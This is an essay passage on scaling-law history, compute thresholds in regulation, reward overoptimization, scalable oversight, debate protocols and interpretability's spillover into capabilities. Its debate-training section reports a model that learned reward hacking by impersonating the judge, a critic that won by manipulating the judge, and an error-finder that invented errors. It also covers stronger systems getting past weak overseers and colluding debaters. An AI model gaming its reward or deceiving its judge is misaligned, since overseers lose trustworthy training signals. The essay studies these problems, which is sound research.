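Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each of its 175 billion weights. Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest model of its type by early 2022, had 530 billion weights and was trained on only 270 billion tokens.

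### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues worked at DeepMind, which had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. Their analysis implied that a model about a quarter the size, trained on about four times as much text, would perform better for the same compute. They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

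Chinchilla did better than Gopher on almost every test. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 percent against Gopher's 60.0, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 percent against 54.4. In 2021, 73 competitive forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4 percent. Chinchilla passed that level more than a year early.

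According to the formula, Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. With the refitted constants, its predicted loss includes a penalty of 0.13 for limited data and 0.05 for limited size. For Chinchilla, the two penalties are about 0.08 each. The formula also implies that a run that balanced model size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

This is good evidence for the rule, because the prediction came before the test and Chinchilla was a large, expensive model. But the test compared only two models, and Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the optimizer from Adam to AdamW and adjusted the tokenizer. They found that Chinchilla's unprompted text was about as toxic as Gopher's, so there was no comparable change in this one measure related to safety.

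A smaller model is also cheaper to run, so many developers now deliberately exceed Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, which had become a common rule of thumb. Halving Chinchilla's size and doubling its data would roughly halve the cost of every answer, and the formula predicts that the loss would rise by only about 0.005.

### Why Kaplan's exponent was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan's team had erred by using the same learning-rate schedule for every length of training. Porian and colleagues tested this by reproducing the 2020 result and then correcting one thing at a time. On one of their two datasets, the reproduction gave an exponent of 0.84. Counting the compute in the network's last layer, which Kaplan's team had left out, lowered it to 0.71. That layer accounts for about 10 percent of the compute in the larger models but most of it in the smallest ones,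 so leaving it out distorts the trend.

The next problem was the warm-up, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team had used the same warm-up for every model, and it was so long that small models needed extra data to complete it. Shortening it reduced the exponent to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate schedule to the length of training, which Hoffmann and colleagues had thought essential, only reduced it further to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and the optimizer separately for each model size brought it to 0.50, even with a constant learning rate after the warm-up.

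In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Kaplan's team had left the embedding weights out of its parameter count. These weights turn tokens into lists of numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's law as correct, simulated models in Kaplan's size range without counting the embeddings, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. The mistake therefore came mostly from how parameters were counted in small models, and it became expensive because developers applied the result to models a hundred times larger.

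Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their own equations contradicted each other at roughly $10^{24}$ operations, give or take a factor of ten, because their rule added data too slowly to prevent overfitting. They concluded that their laws must break down at or before that point. The training compute of both GPT-3 and Gopher fell within that range.

Pearce and Song say that the discrepancy led to "vast amounts of compute" being used inefficiently. Following the 2020 law as an instruction therefore probably made models somewhat worse than they could have been. But the law also correctly forecast that larger models would keep improving, and that forecast may have sped up AI much more than the inefficiency slowed it.

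### A forecast made for the sake of safety

Some of the people behind the scaling work had safety in mind. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation between the founders of Anthropic, Chris Olah recalled that the safety team Dario Amodei had started at OpenAI did the work. Olah said its members thought forecasting AI trends would help people take both the team and the problem of safety seriously, and Amodei agreed. Amodei and Kaplan were among those who left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

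In the same conversation, Amodei also said more directly that the whole reason for scaling up language models was that earlier ones "weren't smart enough" for RLHF. On this account, greater capability was an intended step towards safety research rather than a side effect of it (a "capabilities externality"). Both explanations are recollections from people with an interest in how the story sounds. The 2020 paper's discussion section doesn't mention safety, and it recommends more work on ways to train large models.

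A scaling law predicts what will happen if someone pays for a larger model, so unlike a weather forecast, it can affect whether the predicted event happens. Suppose a training run costs \$10 million and will bring in \$30 million if the larger model is much better, and nothing otherwise. An investor who sees a 25 percent chance of success expects \$7.5 million back and declines. If a scaling law raises that estimate to 80 percent, the expected return becomes \$24 million and the investor pays for the run, even though the law hasn't changed how good the model would be.

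A forecast that attracts investment is therefore not neutral. In the margin model, the chance that it will be used for capabilities, $p_c$, is close to 1. How far it brings dangerous capabilities forward depends on what others would have done without it. Kaplan and colleagues noted that a 2017 study had already found related trends, and that another paper with similar predictions appeared just after they finished. Others would soon have known about the pattern, but they might have taken longer to act on it, since one of the founders remembered the field as averse to ambitious ideas until about 2022.

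The essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* takes the harshest view of this history. It argues that researchers who cared about safety joined others in accelerating development, and it lists the scaling of OpenAI's GPT models first among five courses of action to examine. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* treats predictable progress as a reason to work on safety, and names differentially accelerating safety research as a key goal.

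It is hard to establish whether the forecasts made people take safety seriously. The founders recalled a White House meeting in 2023 where officials said they were watching AI companies closely. But the public had been using ChatGPT for months by then, and that must have been more persuasive than loss curves. Nobody has estimated how much attention safety would have received without the scaling laws, so the intended benefit remains much less certain than the investment.

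### How much progress came from better instructions

The effect of the instruction is easier to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute $C$ to reach some loss and a new one needs only $C/f(C)$, the gain is $f(C)$. The paper writes the gain as a function of $C$ because some improvements reduce compute by a larger factor in larger training runs.

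They trained small models with and without well-known improvements, then extrapolated to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, their figure for 2023. Relative to the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, they reconstructed a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012:

| Change | Gain in 2023 | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 times | 72% |
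| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times | 12% |

The gains multiply, so their shares of the total are calculated with logarithms. Changing the architecture and rebalancing the budget together account for $(\ln 352 + \ln 3.7)/\ln 3360$, or 88 percent. The largest part came from the Transformer, which engineers designed for translating text and which was not a product of theory. Better optimizers each contributed less than a factor of two.

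Only the gain from rebalancing model size and training data can be credited to scaling research. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, this 3.7-fold gain brings each later level of capability forward by about seven months. The counterfactual speed-up is at most that, because someone else would probably have noticed that the large models of 2021 were trained on too little data.

The estimates are also uncertain. The Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. Small errors in the fitted exponents make a large difference over that range, although the two big changes still accounted for most of the logarithmic gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25 percent. Researchers have also spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling Transformers, so a better-tuned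 LSTM might come closer to a Transformer's performance.

Another weakness is that nobody knows which rule developers followed. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3.7-fold gain by assuming that developers followed Kaplan's rule before Chinchilla and Hoffmann's afterwards. But OpenAI gave GPT-3 175 billion weights, and Kaplan's published constants imply a best size of 300 to 500 billion, depending on the batch size. By the refitted formula, a balanced split would have saved about 40 percent of GPT-3's compute, which is a gain of about 1.6-fold. The developers of the best-known models therefore probably gained less than 3.7-fold from the rebalancing.

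In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew from about 8 times at the weakest performance level they compared to 29 times at a stronger one. They extrapolated it to 77 times at 2017 budgets and 352 times at 2023 budgets. If gains like these grow with compute, a forecast that persuades companies to spend more also makes methods they already have more valuable.

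### Compute thresholds in law

Regulators can also use the link between compute and performance. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, but can't test the model until it exists. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act therefore presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. By Hoffmann's estimates, an efficient run of that size would train a model of about 280 billion weights on 5.9 trillion tokens, using 17 times as much compute as Chinchilla.

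The United States set a higher threshold in a 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the order as revoked. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that California's SB 53 uses the same figure.

The European threshold is outdated. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision that would also let developers contest the presumption. The European Commission can change the threshold on its own, but had not committed to doing so by April 2026. That month, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of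 models would probably pass it within months. The rules were due to become enforceable that August. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to raise the threshold to $10^{26}$ and review it regularly, and adds that no regulator can independently check the compute that developers report.

A higher training-compute threshold would exempt ordinary models but miss more of the dangerous ones. Better methods already weaken any fixed threshold. After a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7, a run just under $10^{25}$ operations gives results that used to take $3.7 \times 10^{25}$. Developers can also shift compute from training to use by letting a model reason for longer or try many answers. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that needs $10^{26}$ training operations in a model that answers directly, but perhaps only $10^{24}$ in one that uses more compute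 per answer. Neither the EU nor the US threshold included compute used to run the model.

Compute thresholds can also miss specialised models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concerns a biology model trained with about $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the European threshold. Article 51 lets the Commission designate such a model because of its capabilities, but this is slower than applying the threshold and requires the Commission to judge the model itself.

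Compute thresholds are still the clearest case of legislation that relies on the pattern scaling research describes. It is less clear how much credit the research deserves, because legislators could have noticed that the most capable models came from the largest training runs even if no one had fitted a scaling law.

### From loss to abilities

For safety, a forecast of loss is useful only if it helps predict what a model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide sudden changes in capability. Gopher and Chinchilla show how loosely the two can be connected. Their losses differ by only about 1.3 percent under the refitted formula, yet Chinchilla's accuracy on MMLU was 7.6 percentage points higher. Nobody could have used the formula to predict that gain, or to predict that Chinchilla would do worse than Gopher at formal logic and college mathematics.

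OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 showed that a developer can sometimes use smaller models to predict a larger model's success on a particular kind of task. Such forecasts have since become harder to make from training compute alone, because companies now get much of a model's ability from further training and from letting it reason at length. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in compute in the first stage of training would have, a gain that a regulator looking only at that stage would have missed.

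### When to stop optimizing a reward

Scaling laws can also describe a failure. The reward model in RLHF, which predicts people's preferences, is imperfect, so a language model trained against it for too long mostly learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized answers against the smaller models, and scored those answers with the large one.

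They measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original ones. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ are new fitted constants, with different values in each formula. "Best of $n$" means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score, while "RL" means training with PPO. In both cases the true reward rises and then falls, with its peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best of $n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for RL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it with $n$ up to 60,000.

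Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more useful optimization before the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were hardly better than chance. A language model five times larger benefited less from the optimization but began to decline at almost the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a more capable model to exploit the reward model's errors sooner.

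The practical question is how far to optimize with a given amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answered it with a proof and then tested the answer. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a divergence of at most $K$, the average improvement in true reward is at most

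$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The limit from $K$ takes only a few lines to prove. For any positive $t$, the improvement is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and choosing $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ makes this as small as possible, namely $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit from $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The developer knows nothing about the rest, and the best of that many normal draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ above the average.

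A developer should therefore let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the amount of feedback. Stopping earlier wastes feedback, and going further risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Feedback has steeply diminishing returns. If every answer were relevant, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by only about 24 percent. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, formulas of this form explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. The experiments again used a reward model with 70 billion weights in place of human raters, so the results don't cover errors that people make and the model doesn't.

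Over-optimization remains a problem even without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in direct preference optimization. A law that predicts the peak helps developers avoid training a model to please its raters by deceiving them, but it also helps a company get the most useful product out of its data. The safety benefit is more direct than that of Chinchilla's rule because the law describes the failure itself.

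### Can oversight keep up?

A more ambitious use of scaling laws is to predict whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than the ones they already trust. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) treats supervision as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system trying to get past it. It rates models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven. It also fits curves showing how each side's skill at a particular game rises with general ability.

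From these curves, Engels and colleagues calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, and every step has to succeed. With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the best chain succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in a debate game and between 9 and 14 percent of the time in three other games. The rates fell further for stronger systems. They compare their approach with safety rules for nuclear reactors, which in the United States require the expected rate of core damage to be less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

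This result could give a developer a reason not to rely on a weak overseer. It gives almost no help in making a model more capable, unlike a better way to split a training budget. However, the games are crude stand-ins for real supervision, and the fitted curves come from models such as GPT-4o, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. Anyone basing a decision on the success rates would first have to measure them again with current models.

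## Theory done for the sake of safety

Debate gave a weak overseer the best chance of success among the four oversight games that Engels and colleagues measured. The case for debate began with a theorem proved by people who wanted to make AI safer. Other theorists with the same aim have tried to explain what networks learn and to define when a reward is safe to optimize.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

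*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. RLHF works only when people can tell good answers from bad ones. Debate is meant for questions where they can't, and it relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

To study this claim, they replaced the human with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If a single AI system shows $H$ a solution to check, $H$ can settle the problems in the class NP, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. With two debaters, Alice makes a statement $a_1$, Bob replies with $b_1$, and so on. Alice can force a win if

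$$\exists a_1\,\forall b_1\,\exists a_2\,\forall b_2 \cdots\; H(Q, a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2, \dots) = 1$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until the judge sides with her. By a textbook theorem, every problem in PSPACE takes this form for some $H$. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP. A polynomial-time judge can therefore settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly.

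Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$), and how many of them lie in the lower and upper halves of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too. Bob points to it, and Alice splits that half in the same way. After 100 halvings they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime, having done about 100 additions and one primality test in all.

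Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only". The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who applies $H$ without error. In their one experiment, the judge was a classifier that saw only six pixels of an image of a handwritten digit. Having debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

### Obfuscated arguments

The assumption of unlimited computing power mattered. In 2020, Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the faulty step.

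Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains an actual factor. Bob knows that she is lying about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to say which. If he guesses, he will probably challenge a true statement and lose. An honest debater with a long, correct proof can look much like Alice to the judge.

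Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. An honest debater then needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is, so a person might read only a few sentences of a long contract. They verified one of their main theorems in the proof checker Lean. But a model may know something from patterns in its data without having an argument it could write out.

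The same three researchers and others returned to shorter debates in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). Alice divides her claim into sub-claims, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the factoring example, Bob can give each range a 10 percent chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she can't show that any of his estimates is far off, and Bob wins without finding the flaw.

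The theorem shows that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to roughly a fixed multiple of the share of questions she answers correctly. His strategy takes more computing than hers, by a factor that includes $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in each step. This term is 64 for two sub-claims and more than a billion for ten, so each step can have only a few sub-claims.

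Honest arguments must also be able to win, which requires them to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of them would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, and $\rho$ is about 4. If only 50 do, one wrong study is enough to change it, and $\rho$ is 50. The first preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who then joined the project found and fixed the error.

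*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which the same three people wrote with a fourth, gives a simpler protocol. Bob either objects that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of her sub-claims at random for further debate. If Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support her claim when at most 49 do, at least 17 of her 66 statements are false, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking a false one. If his chance is at least $1/\rho$ at each level, he has a chance of at least $\rho^{-d}$ of leading the judge to a false statement after $d$ levels. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so 293 repetitions catch a lie with 99 percent probability. Checking everything would mean examining about 970,000 statements.

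Under this protocol, honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, and this guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, so further improvement requires assumptions about how people judge. The protocol helps least with strict proofs. If all $q$ steps of a proof must be right, then $\rho = q$ and the method saves nothing over checking every step.

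Other theorists have asked how much of a debate the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for a very broad class of problems, including all of PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Lengthening the question from a thousand bits to a million would roughly double that number. The proof does not limit the debaters' computing power, so it leaves the problem of obfuscated arguments open.

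### Debate in experiments and in training

In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

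*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics with 507 people, chosen so that about half began with the wrong general belief. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while questioning a single AI adviser did not improve it. There were only two possible answers, so 57.6 percent is still not much better than guessing. Companies would probably use AI judges for most training, and the results for those varied. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent, while that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, which could be due to chance.

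Debate has to work in training if it is to shape models. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported some earlier success. The largest test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. RLAIF is like RLHF but uses an AI system's judgments in place of people's. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge did not see the correct answers, but the researchers used them to measure how often it was fooled.

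Without a critic, the model soon learned reward hacking, getting a high reward without doing the task properly. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when training used the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more important in practice because a developer can't tell when to stop training on tasks without known answers.

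However, the critic also learned to manipulate the judge. Unless the researchers limited the length of its criticisms, it won almost every debate by writing long ones, whether or not the solution was correct. With this judge, lying was evidently not harder than refuting a lie. The experiment had only two or three turns and did not break claims into sub-claims, so the later theorems don't explain its success. They do share an idea with it, and Jonah Brown-Cohen worked on all of them.

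In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they would discard the critic after training and keep only the model that proposes solutions. They hope this will stop bad habits from forming, such as a coding agent tampering with its tests. They also warn that the theory requires both systems to try to win, so it gives no protection if they collude. Google DeepMind has not announced using the method for a released model.

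If debate training works, it will probably raise capabilities too. Training currently works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want debate to supply a good reward for "fuzzy" tasks such as open-ended research. Such a reward would make models more trustworthy at these tasks and also much better at them.

Something similar has already happened in mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to write proofs, another to find errors in them, and a third to check whether those errors were real. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human scored 90. Li and colleagues call this training "debate-like". But Shao and colleagues say they added the third model for a practical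 reason, because the error-finder could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the errors. They might well have thought of this without any theory of debate.

The name "debate" can also mislead. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), copies of ChatGPT read each other's answers and revised their own, which raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77 to 85 percent. These copies cooperate and have no judge. The paper cites Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* as its inspiration.

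### Singular learning theory

Debate treats a model as a black box. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies what goes on inside it, and why networks with far more weights than training examples still do well on new data. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares the present state of AI to the early days of steam, before thermodynamics, when engineers improved engines by trial and error and boilers exploded.

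The theory begins with an idealised learner that gives every setting of the weights a probability, which is higher the better the setting fits the data. Consider a region of settings around a good solution $w^*$. Its total probability depends on how well $w^*$ fits and on how many nearby settings fit almost as well. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of settings in the region whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$,

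$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. With $n$ examples, the settings that matter are those within about $1/n$ of the minimum, so the region's probability is roughly proportional to $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$, where $L$ is the loss at $w^*$. Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy:

$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

The learner favours regions with low free energy. In an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with $d$ weights, $\lambda = d/2$, but $\lambda$ is smaller if some weights can change without changing the loss. For example, when a hidden unit always outputs zero, its outgoing weights have no effect. The coefficient therefore measures how complex a solution is in practice, whatever its number of weights.

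The formula implies that a learner can switch suddenly from one solution to another. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a $\lambda$ of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a $\lambda$ of 60. The formula favors the simple one at first, because 50 extra units of complexity outweigh a small difference in loss, but favors the complex one beyond about 54,500 examples. In the theory, with enough data, the expected error on new data also exceeds the best possible by about $\lambda/n$. For ordinary statistical models that excess is $d/2n$, so a low $\lambda$ would explain why a huge network need not overfit.

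Real networks learn by gradient descent rather than this idealised process, so researchers have to test whether its predictions carry over. They estimate $\lambda$ by making small random moves around the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises. In 2024 Hoogland and others did this throughout the training of a language model with about three million weights. Changes in the estimate divided the training into stages. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, then longer phrases, and later how to continue patterns from earlier in the same text. This supports the idea that the coefficient tracks what a network has learned, though the model was very small.

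By 2025 the researchers were using the same mathematics to study how a model would respond to a slight change in its training data. Hoogland reports that this helped predict the results of retraining on altered data. The researchers also used it to identify the parts of a small language model that continue repeated patterns. Early in 2026 George Wang and Daniel Murfet reversed the method and used it to choose training data. By giving some text more weight, they could speed up or delay the development of those parts.

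Hoogland calls this aim "patterning". He hopes that a mature theory will let developers make systems with "the values, capabilities, goals that you want". FAR.AI, which published his talk, summarises the hope as precise control over capabilities and values. This is an unusually plain statement that one theory could advance both safety and capabilities. Hoogland argues that alignment techniques are ordinary training techniques applied to different data, so a way of choosing data to make a model honest would probably also help make it better at programming. Nobody has yet shown that singular learning theory has made a commercial model safer or more capable.

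### When a reward is safe to optimize

In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking. A developer wants a high true reward but trains on a substitute, the proxy. The proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the learner can choose any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

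The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is the sum, over all pairs of situation and action, of each pair's frequency times its reward. The expected true reward and the expected proxy reward are therefore linear functions of the same frequencies. Unless the two functions always rise and fall together, or one is constant, some change in the frequencies raises one and lowers the other. Suppose a program's true value is its features plus its clarity, and the proxy is features plus 0.9 times clarity. Adding 0.95 to features and subtracting 1 from clarity raises the proxy by 0.05 and lowers the true value by 0.05.

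This example also shows why the theorem changed little in practice. It establishes that almost every proxy is hackable, but not how much harm hacking will do or whether training will lead to it. Developers went on using proxies because they had nothing better. Gao and colleagues' measurements of how far to optimize a reward were more directly useful. Kenton and colleagues cite the formal definition, but they measured hacking by how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers.

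A later theorem came closer to giving an instruction. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues assumed that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ under some trusted starting policy. If one measures both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes. With $r = 0.9$, a proxy gain of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, the true gain is at least 0.63. With $r = 0.5$ it is at least 0.27, and if $\chi^2$ then rises to 2, the bound no longer guarantees any gain. RLHF usually limits a different measure of change, the KL divergence between the policies' choices of action. Limiting $\chi^2$ worked better in several of their experiments, but there is little sign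 that large developers have switched.

Theorems like Skalse's may be most useful for abandoning bad ideas early. ARC, a research nonprofit that Christiano founded, rejects any alignment method for which it can think of a plausible way to fail. This lets it rule out most algorithms without the expense of building them. ARC concedes that it may reject methods that would work in practice because of some feature of real networks. It is also trying to formalise explanations of how networks behave, so that a developer could notice when a new input might make a model act strangely.

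### Induction heads and the search for a faster transformer

The best-documented case of safety research contributing to capabilities comes from interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside. Its methods are mostly experimental, but its goal, like that of theory, is general knowledge about networks. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head uses the earlier occurrence to make "Dalloway" more likely as the next word. The researchers argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

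Later that year, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this finding to design a new architecture called H3. In a transformer, attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length $n$. State space models, including H3, keep a running summary of the text instead, and H3's computation grows in proportion to $n \log n$. If a text grows from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens, attention needs about 1,000 times as much computation and H3 about 47 times as much. But earlier state space models were worse than transformers at language. Fu and colleagues turned the induction head's task into a simple test, found that the older models did badly on it, and designed H3 to pass.

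H3 nearly matched a transformer at predicting ordinary text. A hybrid that kept two attention layers did slightly better than a transformer when both had 125 million weights. Hybrids with up to 2.7 billion weights also did well, and could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers. Hyena followed in 2023 and also drew on the induction head work. It matched transformers with 20 percent less training compute on texts of about 2,000 tokens, and its central operation was about 100 times as fast as attention on texts of 64,000 tokens.

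This case passes most of the tests for a causal link. The designers cited the finding, built on it and measured the gain. It is less clear how much time the finding saved. Work on state space models for long sequences was well under way by 2020, and people adapting them to language would probably soon have noticed that they were bad at recalling earlier text.

Some safety researchers took H3 as a warning. They argued that capabilities work is easier than alignment work and has more people doing it, so any general insight into networks will mostly be used for capabilities. On this view, interpretability researchers should study narrower questions, such as what a model values. Others thought H3 should change few minds. They pointed out that clever changes to architectures rarely keep their advantage at large scale, and that interpretability was still too weak to help either capabilities or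 alignment much. They also questioned whether insights would matter more for capabilities just because that work is easier. If there are many ways to improve capabilities, one more adds little, while a single workable method could matter a lot for alignment. But if one such insight did lead to a big advance in capabilities, its effect could outweigh that of many insights that led nowhere.

Neither H3 nor Hyena replaced the transformer in leading chatbots. However, Dao and Albert Gu built on the H3 design in Mamba, a state space model from late 2023, and again used the induction task as a test. By 2025 Nvidia and IBM had released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. A descendant of Hyena became the basis of Evo 2, a model of DNA that can read a million letters at a time. The claim that nothing lasting would come of H3 was therefore too strong, though these later systems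 also needed many ideas unrelated to induction heads.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) treats such cases as successes. Besides H3 and a related model called BASED, he mentions Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, who in 2013 found a better image classifier by visualising a network's features. He also credits analysis with the extra "register" tokens that improved image models, and with better ways of encoding word order, which helped language models read much longer texts.

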